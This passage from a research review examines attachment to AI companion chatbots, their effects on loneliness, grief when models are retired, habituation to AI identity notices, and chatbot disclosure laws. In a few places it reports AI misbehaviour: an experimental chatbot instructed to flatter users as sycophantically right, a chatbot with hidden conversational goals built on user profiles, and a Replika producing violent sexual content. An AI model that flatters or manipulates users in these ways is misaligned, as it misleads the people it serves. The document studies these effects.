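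Knowing what the AI was may have limited attachment without preventing it. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that lavish emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what people expect from something that isn't human. The team checked coherence separately, and differences in it did not explain the result.

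Using an AI can also change people's ideas about what an AI is, even when they know they are talking to one. After a month, participants who had talked to the warm versions rated the likelihood that AI systems in general are conscious about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who had talked to the cold versions. A single conversation did not have this effect, and even after a month most participants thought that AI is not conscious.

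Nobody in the trial believed the partner was human. The trial therefore shows that people can become attached to a partner they know is a machine, but not how much more attached they would have been if they had not known. The small gap in closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found after fifteen minutes could last for months or disappear within a week. A month-long test would require researchers to deceive people about a growing friendship, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse it.

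### Does the company help?

Researchers have also asked whether an AI's company leaves people better off. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), half of the participants chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day and half played *New York Times* word games. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked people to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. Participants in both trials therefore knew that they were using AI. In Li, Folk and colleagues' *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), students texted every day with either a supportive chatbot called Sam or a randomly chosen fellow student.

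| Trial | Participants and length | Comparison | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | Depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness, social ties | No detectable difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 21 days | Word games | Loneliness, social health, effects on relationships | No overall difference |
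| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Usual routine | Loneliness, life satisfaction, depressive feelings, isolation | Worse on all four with AI |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-semester students, two weeks | Texting another student, or writing a journal | Loneliness | Fell only among those texting another student |

None of the four trials found that talking to an AI made people less lonely. The French trial was about 80 times as large as the group of 155 who finished Guingrich and Graziano's study, so it could detect much smaller effects. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, which also keep people on a screen, so their study would miss any harm that Replika shares with other solitary pastimes, while the French comparison group carried on with their lives.

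Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the French participants enjoyed their conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking with AI may prolong brooding or reinforce a grievance and leave someone less inclined to call a friend. The trial did not test that explanation, and the time spent chatting may account for some of the effect.

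Averages can hide people who respond strongly. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants who most wanted company at the start saw Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with family and friends. However, they were judging these effects themselves, and their scores on a standard scale of social health did not change to match. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the study.

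The student trial suggests that conversations with a chatbot may lack give-and-take, even when its replies are kind. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to reciprocate that empathy with a person. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li explains that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Some committed users still try to give something back. The woman who values Replika because it will not reject her considers what she owes it as a partner, and backs up its chats at least once a month.

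Randomized trials last a few weeks and mostly enroll people who were not looking for a companion, so longer studies have had to follow people who chose one. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study led by Aalto University in Finland, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). It compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and compared both with the posts of similar people. The users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They had all named the app in public, so they presumably knew it was an AI.

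The team also interviewed 18 companion users, whose attachment seemed to deepen through the same stages as a human relationship. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that an undemanding companion makes human relationships seem to take more effort, so that "over time, people stop reaching out". But many interviewees had turned to a companion during grief, loneliness or a breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot fully remove the effect of a recent event, such as a divorce the week before someone installed the app.

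Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other, according to *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, reports that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may have made them lonelier.

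*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Nearly two thirds of the original respondents dropped out of the study, and although the researchers adjusted their models for this, no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

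### Mourning a model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI ended developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who wrote, "I cried all morning," after losing the old model. In posts quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users said GPT-4o had a "soul", and one compared the switch to "meeting a new person".

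Other companion users have had similar losses. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues summarize. Kirk and colleagues cite a *Vice* article from February 2023 about Replika users in crisis after changes to the app's erotic roleplay, which felt to the users like sudden rejection. One Character.AI user wrote of sobbing because the creator of a favorite bot had deleted their account, and every story the user had made with the bot was gone.

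Essentialism about kinds predicts that people will value a companion less because it is a machine, while essentialism about individuals predicts that they will refuse a substitute for the one they have. Children in Hood and Bloom's experiment resisted even a perfect copy of a treasured blanket, though nobody mistakes a blanket for a person. Telling users that their companion is an AI does not change the time they have spent talking to it, which may be why the same person can describe a chatbot as make-believe and still mourn it.

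The comparison with the blanket is imperfect because GPT-5 was not a copy of GPT-4o. Users could tell the two apart, and some complained about reasoning errors and uneven performance. They may have missed GPT-4o for its qualities, as a person can miss a discontinued perfume because they liked the smell. The title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, suggests that the newer models were not measurably less empathic, although users called them "cold" and "soulless". Either those users noticed something the assessment did not detect, or they missed GPT-4o itself and described the loss as a lack of warmth. Posts under a protest hashtag cannot settle this, since they come from the people who minded most and had reason to describe the loss vividly.

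Some users seem to believe in a hidden self behind the text. The woman who backs up her Replika's chats once had nightmares after it produced a description of sexual violence. She told Manoli and colleagues that when Replikas write something hurtful, "this is not them", and blamed programming that she said Replikas do not control. Her view resembles the placeholder essence that Medin and Ortony described.

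Her backups, however, suggest that she would accept a copy, unlike the children. Another Replika user was heartbroken by replies from her chatbot suggesting a week or two apart, so she erased the conversation from its memory. A companion's history with its user is largely text, which software can copy exactly, unlike the physical history of a wedding ring. To test whether users also care about the individual companion, researchers could offer them the same companion with the same memories and tell some that it is the original and others that it is a duplicate.

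Part of the bond may also move easily to another chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk once a week for four weeks with a generic program called Study Bot. At first they viewed it differently from their own companions, but the two views began to converge in the third week. People who saw a great deal in their own companion also tended to see more in Study Bot. This suggests that users bring much of the relationship with them, and that someone who loses one model may come to see its replacement in much the same way. But the study did not ask participants to give up their own companions.

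Learning how a companion was designed may disturb a bond more than learning that it is AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month talking with Day, a chatbot they knew was AI. The researchers then showed them the profile the system had built of each person and the hidden goals behind its conversations. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The study had too few participants to show how often each reaction occurs, and it does not show whether the disenchantment lasts.

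## Does the effect of disclosure fade with repetition?

Someone who opens a companion app every evening may read several hundred times a year that the companion is AI, but most experiments on AI labels last a single session. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health misinformation, notes that such experiments cannot explain the effects of repeated exposure.

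A disclosure that works the first time could weaken because people stop noticing it after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may still notice it but become less bothered by AI.

The average effect of an AI label can fade because fewer readers take the label in or because it bothers them less. As a hypothetical example, suppose a label lowers ratings by 0.30 SD among readers who take it in, and 80% do. The average drop is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 SD. If the average drop is only 0.12 SD a year later, perhaps just 40% of readers now take the label in, or perhaps 80% still do and it bothers them half as much. A company can fix the first problem by redesigning the label, but a redesign does nothing for readers who see the label and no longer care. If they stopped caring because AI improved, there may be nothing to fix.

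### Seventy warnings in three weeks

The best measurements of habituation to notices come from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it. It compares later warnings with that model, and the closer the match, the less attention the person pays. The model weakens during a break from the warnings, so some attention should return.

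They tested this by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, 160 of them security warnings, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others alternated between four designs, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings recurred within a session. People rested their eyes on an average of 9.1 places per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Some attention returned overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Both measures fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

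People don't ordinarily see 160 warnings in 15 minutes, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a screen listed what the app would be able to do. More than a third of these lists included something the researchers had told students never to accept, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. Students who recommended too many apps with such permissions risked losing course credit.

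The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about 71 warnings each. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warning screen always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose screen kept changing rejected 76%.

Inattention may not explain the whole decline. Students who accepted a risky app came to no harm, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms, and those who rejected an app had to find another. But both groups had these reasons to give in, and changing the screen's appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline. When the experiment ended, students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. Evidently they still thought the permissions were dangerous, even though many had stopped acting on that concern.

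Besides changing how warnings look, giving people a break from them and showing them less often seem to slow the decline. In the field experiment, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were roughly twice as high after a break of a day or more, though this estimate is imprecise. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the share of people who immediately spotted a change in a dialog box's message fell by two thirds when the box appeared more often. For the same reason, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires the health warnings on cigarette packs to rotate.

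Habituation may also spread from one kind of notice to another. In a 2009 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarize, people remembered how they had responded to earlier security warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk was different. Someone who has spent years dismissing cookie banners might therefore do the same with an AI notice the first time it appears.

### Would people tune out an AI notice?

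Several writers expect the effect to fade. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that people will see so many AI labels that most will stop noticing them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that users come to treat repeated AI disclaimers as routine background text, but it bases this on earlier research and does not measure it. The newsletter behavioralinsight, in *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, mentions a 2026 study in which AI labels on social media had much less influence on sharing after 18 days. The newsletter does not name the study, and the labels were on content, so this is at most weak evidence that identity notices lose their effect.

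No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the effect fades by repeating an AI identity notice over days or weeks and measuring whether people's reactions weakened. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use chatbots, call how best to remind people that chatbots are not human "a critical research priority", according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

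Security warnings are an imperfect guide to identity notices. Each warning concerns a new app that might be dangerous, while an identity notice states a fact that stays true, so a user needs to learn it only once. In the British persuasion experiment, nearly everyone knew without a notice what they had been talking to, and they would have lost little by ignoring one. Habituation matters more if the notice is meant to remind users of the fact at a particular moment, such as when a lonely user is about to act on a companion's advice. The students in the app experiment also knew which permissions were dangerous, but accepted them anyway.

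Repetition could also make a reminder more painful. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that people who turn to a chatbot out of loneliness could become more distressed when reminded that it is not human, and that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. Making the reminder red and jiggling so that it stays noticeable could hurt lonely users more, since some users of companion chatbots are already upset that their companion is not a person.

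Researchers could adapt a method from *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which concerns experts who receive an algorithm's advice again and again. It splits the algorithm's effect at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect the algorithm would have at a given time on people meeting it for the first time, and the habituation effect is the difference that earlier exposure makes. Habituation can change how often people yield to the algorithm, how much yielding affects them, or both. For AI notices, the equivalents are how many people take in the notice and how strongly those people react.

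A month-long test of reminders would need three groups. Everyone would learn on the first day that the chatbot is AI, so nobody would be deceived.

| Group | Days 2 to 27 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No reminders | None | None |
| Daily reminders | One every day | One more |
| Late reminder | None | Their first |

If the late reminder changes how people behave on day 28 but the 27th daily reminder does not, people have stopped paying attention to the daily reminders. If neither changes behavior on day 28, although the first daily reminder did on day 2, people probably mind AI less after a month of using it.

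Researchers would also need a good way to tell who had noticed the reminder. Asking people is unreliable, because in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, about three in ten of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A better test would be to change the wording without warning and count how many people notice, as in the dialog-box experiment.

### Do people come to mind AI less?

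The longest series of comparable label experiments, by Raj and colleagues, ran from March 2023 to June 2024. The penalty for AI-labeled writing persisted to the end, and familiarity with AI tools made no consistent difference to it. But the series is a poor record of change over time because the labels, texts and rating questions varied. The first experiment compared "ChatGPT" with "a poet", while later ones compared "an advanced AI model" with "a participant in a prior study". These differences could hide a modest decline. Fifteen months is also a short time, and the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that Raj and colleagues say it is unclear whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI content spreads.

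In a newer experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two stories of about 200 words, labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or given no author label. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether readers would recommend the story. But the study was too small to show whether the penalty is fading. With about 85 people in each group, the margin of error on a comparison between two labels is roughly ±0.3 SD. If the true penalty were still the 0.24 SD that Raj and colleagues found, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three.

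Zhao's replication of the empathy study by Rubin and colleagues suggests the opposite, because the penalty was about as large with a newer model as in the original. These are the only two cases here in which researchers ran nearly the same label experiment at different times, and neither supports a firm conclusion about a trend.

Comparing heavy and light users of AI does not settle the question either. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label did not change how persuasive a message was, regardless of people's prior experience with AI. Borrowers with more AI experience reacted less strongly to the lender's chatbot in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, but frequent AI users still distrusted other people who admitted to using AI. In Todasco and Cesare's study, people who thought well of AI were more likely to recommend a story labeled as AI-written, but no more likely to recommend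 one labeled as human-written. People who dislike AI use it less, so even a clear difference between heavy and light users would not show that use makes people more tolerant.

Studies that follow the same people are better suited to testing whether the effect fades. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. They then assigned each person a partner at random and told them whether it was a human or an AI. After five minutes of text conversation, people rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had originally chosen an AI. This supports the suspicion that AI replies did so well in the studies by Wenger and colleagues partly because readers had picked them. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time,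 including those who had asked for a human.

The same team then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who talked to an AI for five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Over the month, people's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only if their conversations turned personal.

However, repeated use does not make people like everything about AI more. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI's early lead in appeal shrank and emotional conversations also became less appealing, while ratings of the AI's helpfulness stayed stable. People can evidently find a chatbot less appealing over time while becoming more willing to confide in it. Kirk and colleagues measured how engaging each conversation was, while Shi and colleagues measured whom people would turn to next. Someone may return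 to a listener who is always available without enjoying the conversations more.

Neither study varied the label, so they do not show whether people who have talked with an AI for a month still rate the same words lower when they are labeled as AI-written. A person could become happy to confide in an AI and still value a sympathetic message less when they know an AI wrote it.

### Does time favor essence or quality?

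The penalty should shrink as AI improves if it comes from doubts about quality, but persist as people get used to AI if it comes from a missing human essence. The evidence so far leans towards the penalty persisting for creative and sympathetic writing. Raj and colleagues could not remove it by telling readers how capable AI had become, and Zhao found that a better model did not reduce it.

This supports the essence explanation less than it seems to, because the effort explanation makes the same prediction. A reader can know AI well and still think it writes a poem without effort. Doubts about quality may also take years to fade, because people's opinions lag behind the technology. Wang and colleagues showed readers an AI label on a news article only once, and they caution that such effects could change as people become more familiar with AI.

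The shift towards confiding in AI is harder to explain by essentialism. A missing human essence should matter most in personal conversations, yet these changed people's preferences and impersonal ones did not. But people have other reasons to choose a machine. Before any conversation, Shi and colleagues' participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI (by 0.43 SD) but also more judgmental (by 0.71 SD), and they thought an AI would be more discreet. Someone who discovers that it is easy to talk without fear of judgment may choose the AI next time while still believing that it lacks something.

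Familiarity could also change people's beliefs about AI's nature. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with the warmer versions made people think it slightly more likely that AI systems are conscious. A shrinking penalty would therefore not refute essentialism by itself, because people might still care about inner nature but have changed their minds about what AI has inside. To check for this, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs about AI's nature each time they repeat the label experiment.

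For impersonal tasks, aversion to AI probably comes from doubts about its quality. The meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues found that people preferred AI for these tasks when they thought it more capable than humans. Aversion to AI bookkeepers or route planners should therefore fade as their record improves. Disclosure would then have less effect because customers had correctly learned that the AI was capable.

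### When almost everything carries the label

A label can also lose its effect because it stops giving people information. Suppose that AI makes 20 of every 100 pictures on a website and that the site correctly labels 80% of those 20. Seeing a label raises the chance that a picture is AI-made from one in five to near certainty. A missing label is informative too, because people made 80 of the 84 unlabeled pictures, or 95%.

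Now suppose that AI makes 90 of every 100 pictures and the site still labels 80% of those. Visitors learn little from the label that they would not have guessed. The labeling is as accurate as before, but 18 of the 28 unlabeled pictures are now AI-made, so a visitor who takes an unlabeled picture for human work is wrong about two times in three.

Viewers do seem to infer, at least weakly, that unlabeled images are more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested labels on Instagram-style posts in Germany. An AI label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.27 SD, and seeing labeled images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled ones by about a fifth as much. This second effect is tiny for a single image, but social media users see many images. It also fits Du and colleagues' finding that unlabeled works on a digital art platform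 sold better once automatic labeling began, although some of the makers of those works were evading detection.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) uses a formal model to examine when a platform should require creators to disclose their use of AI. The model compares a platform that detects and labels AI content itself with one where creators must label it or risk a penalty if caught. In the model, viewers value labeled content less and punish creators who hide their AI use. Requiring disclosure is best only when AI content is valuable but not dominant, and when AI saves creators a good deal of money without making human work far too expensive by comparison. When AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI without improving what viewers see. When it is very good, viewers' lower valuation of labeled content and the cost of enforcement discourage creators from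 using a tool that would have improved their work.

That conclusion depends on viewers continuing to rate labeled content lower. If their objections to AI faded, disclosure would hurt creators less, and the case against requiring it for good AI content would weaken. The label would also accomplish less, because fewer viewers would act on it.

Once AI content is the norm, human makers have more reason to label their own work. In a study by Nakano and colleagues, readers often thought better of an author after learning that a text contained no AI-generated content. A "made by a person" label would be rare enough to be informative. But anyone using AI would benefit from attaching it falsely, and readers are poor at telling human writing from AI writing on their own.

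## What do disclosure laws require, and whom do they protect?

Twelve American states have passed laws requiring companion chatbots to tell users they are not human, and since August 2026 the European Union has required almost any chatbot to do the same. The state laws mainly cover people who chose to talk to a chatbot and already know what it is. Nearly all of these laws exempt customer service, although the identity notice that changed behavior most came at the start of a lender's sales calls.

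### Who must tell whom, and when

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is the oldest of these rules and one of the narrowest. It forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if they aim to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law sets no penalty, so the state relies on its general law against unfair business practices, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The bot law does not cover a bot that poses as a friendly neighbor without trying to sell anything or influence a vote. It also does not cover telephone chatbots, because it applies only to online communication.

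Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies much more broadly. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. The system's purpose does not matter, so the lender's chatbot would have to identify itself to a European borrower. No notice is required if the fact is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in that context. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have to give the notice only once, however long a person keeps using the system.

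*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. A system counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it may not cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even though some users mourned GPT-4o.

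New York's statute, as published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. But Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, reports that platforms must also tell users that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". Some users would have learned something new from that statement, because more than a quarter of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed believed that AI is already sentient.

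The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, protects adults less than minors. Operators must notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may notify everyone. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours.

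Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has the strictest notice rules of the three. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours afterward, or every hour for minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the same duties in the enacted version.

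| Law | Who must receive a notice | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2019) | People a bot would otherwise deceive online for a sale or a vote | No set time | Up to $2,500 per violation, under a general law |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone interacting with AI, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York companion law | Every user of a companion | Start (once a day is enough), then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
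| California SB 243 | Adults only if a reasonable person would be misled; all known minors | For minors, at least every three hours | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | Every user of a companion | Start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors | Private lawsuits under consumer protection law |
| California's Adam's Law (duties from July 2027) | Children | "Periodically" in long conversations | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |

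All twelve state laws on companion chatbots require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) show in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots that seem human and can sustain a relationship across several conversations, but five cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Several states forbid chatbots to claim to be human when talking to minors, and Washington's ban covers users of every age.

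California rewrote its rules for minors in Adam's Law, signed in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour reminder for minors and sets no delayed date for the deletion, but the duties that replace it begin on July 1, 2027. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the state will apparently require no special AI notice for minors in the first half of 2027. This may be a drafting oversight, and companies can still send reminders in the meantime.

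### How often would anyone see a reminder?

Suppose someone chats with a companion for 20 minutes three times a day, in the morning, at lunch and at night. The table shows the minimum number of notices this person would see.

| Rule | Notices at the start | Reminders during a chat |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One a day | None |
| Washington, adult | Three a day | None |
| Washington, minor | Three a day | None |
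| California SB 243, adult who could not reasonably be misled | None | None |
| California SB 243, known minor | A disclosure, at no set interval | None |
| EU, Article 50 | One at first use, unless it is obvious | None |

No session lasts an hour, so the interval reminders never appear. Over a year, the user would see about 365 notices in New York and 1,095 in Washington, all at the start of a conversation.

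In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike AI services. They called for a reminder that the content is AI-generated at first use, at each new login and whenever a user shows signs of overreliance. After two hours of continuous use, a separate message would suggest a pause. A user with 20-minute sessions would therefore see reminders during a chat only if the provider judged them to be overly reliant.

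The New York, California and Washington laws don't define when an interaction ends. If a service added up chat time across sessions, this user would reach three hours every third day, and a minor in Washington would get one hourly reminder a day. But "continuing" and "continuous" more naturally describe a single sitting. On that reading, someone who chats for about 34 minutes a day, or four hours a week, would never see a three-hour reminder either.

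These reminders therefore reach people in very long sessions, such as a user who starts at nine in the evening and is still talking at midnight. Lawmakers may reasonably worry most about those people. But most companion users would see only a line at the top of the chat, so reminders during a chat could help or harm only a small group. Under Adam's Law, the old three-hour reminder would be pointless for most children, because a child's session will end after an hour unless a parent changes the setting.

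### The dispute over reminders

Lawmakers who require reminders assume that forgetting what a chatbot is helps people become dependent on it. Washington's legislature found that chatbots are more likely to blur the line between human and artificial interaction for minors, which could lead to emotional dependency. A reminder can help only if attached users have forgotten that the companion is a machine and remembering it weakens their attachment.

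Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute both assumptions in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know their companions are not human, as did the users Manoli and colleagues interviewed. A reminder would tell these people nothing new and might have no effect.

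They also argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip about them. A reminder might therefore encourage users to confide more, and confiding makes people feel closer. Campos-Castillo told Higley that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists, so confiding more would also increase the privacy risk.

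Their most serious worry is about isolated people. Laestadius says a reminder "may backfire by making them feel even more alone." In the extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the companion in its own. Campos-Castillo says one young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in a final message.

The evidence that people confide more when they know they are talking to an AI is mixed. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, surveyed 2,400 people about whether they had told generative AI deeply personal things. Among people who saw the AI as distinctly non-human and also thought its answers followed their own way of thinking, the odds of having done so were about 11 times those in the baseline group. If 5% of the baseline group had confided, for example, about 37% of the other group would have. But the two groups differed in both perceptions at once, and people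 who have confided in an AI may come to see it differently afterward. Experiments that varied the label point the other way, at least for ordinary topics. Kleinert and colleagues found that students wrote less to a partner labeled as AI, and the 22 adults in the study Dolan describes wrote more to the chatbot introduced as human.

Some users feel the sadness that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. In the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, emotional dependence on the AI appeared together with relational harm 25 times, and ten of those cases involved negative emotions. One participant, while sharing personal difficulties with the AI, felt sad about having nobody else to confide in. A legal notice might bring that thought back at a worse moment, or it might make no difference because the person already thinks about it often.

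Supporters of reminders can reply that the opinion paper presents no new data, and that nobody has shown that a reminder causes the distress it predicts. The studies it relies on also leave open whether users would have become even more attached if they had not known what the companion was. One suicide is weak evidence of how a notice will affect millions of users, particularly when nobody knows whether any notice played a part. Reminders may also help by interrupting people after three hours, which gives them a chance to stop even if they learn nothing from the notice. California's reminder for minors includes a suggestion to take a break, but the notices in New York and Washington need not.

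Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders, and they think that carefully worded and timed ones could be useful in some contexts.

The closest direct test, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), recruited 2,800 people. Those who had been in a dispute with someone discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no banner above the chat or one of three: "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot might be sycophantic, or that warning plus the social harms of sycophancy. The researchers then measured how people saw the chatbot, how right they felt and whether they meant to repair the relationship. As the title indicates, the labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

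That result suggests that a plain identity notice has little effect, which agrees with the British persuasion experiment. There, 97.8% of the people who saw the notice remembered it, but it did not make the chatbot's arguments less persuasive. However, the quarrel study covered one conversation rather than a long relationship, and it did not measure attachment or loneliness.

### An illustrative estimate

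The gap in closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found between the human and AI labels (4.17 against 3.72, or 0.45 points) gives a rough idea of what a notice might do. Suppose that a notice lowers closeness by that amount for everyone who had thought the partner was human, and does nothing for anyone who already knew. Then:

average drop = share of people who did not know × 0.45

If 95% of users already know that they are talking to an AI, as is plausible for a companion app, the average drop is 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.02 points. If only 10% know, as might happen with a bot that poses as a person on a dating site, the average drop is 0.90 × 0.45, or about 0.4 points. The same notice would have 18 times the average effect on the dating site.

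These shares are invented, and the margin of error on the 0.45 is almost as large as the estimate. The calculation also assumes that everyone reads and believes the notice. Its weakest assumption is that the notice has no effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI. If the notice lowered their closeness by only 0.05 points, the companion app's average drop would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.07, and most of it would come from people who already knew. The notice could also raise their closeness, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. The effect of a mandate for companion apps therefore depends mainly on how these people respond to the notice, which nobody has measured.

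The estimate also suggests that lawmakers have good reason to limit notices to cases where people might be fooled, as Article 50 and SB 243 do. But under those laws, the risk depends on what a sensible person would believe, and the people who most need protection may be more trusting. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a law for minors signed in October 2026, instead treats a chatbot's output as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones.

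### A reason that does not depend on behavior

Some arguments for disclosure hold even if it changes no one's behavior. A borrower who isn't told that a machine is persuading them to renew a loan has been misled, even if they would have renewed anyway. People also have a legitimate interest in choosing whether to confide in a human or a machine, and they can only do so if they know which is which. In Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants chose a human about three times in five. On this view, a company that hides a machine's identity wrongs the user even if the user enjoys the conversation and never finds out.

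This argument clearly supports requiring a notice to anyone who might be fooled and an honest answer to anyone who asks. It is a weak argument for requiring a companion app to repeat the notice after three hours, because someone who installed the app already knows it is an AI and is not deceived by silence. Defending the repeated notice would require evidence that people lose sight of this fact during long conversations.

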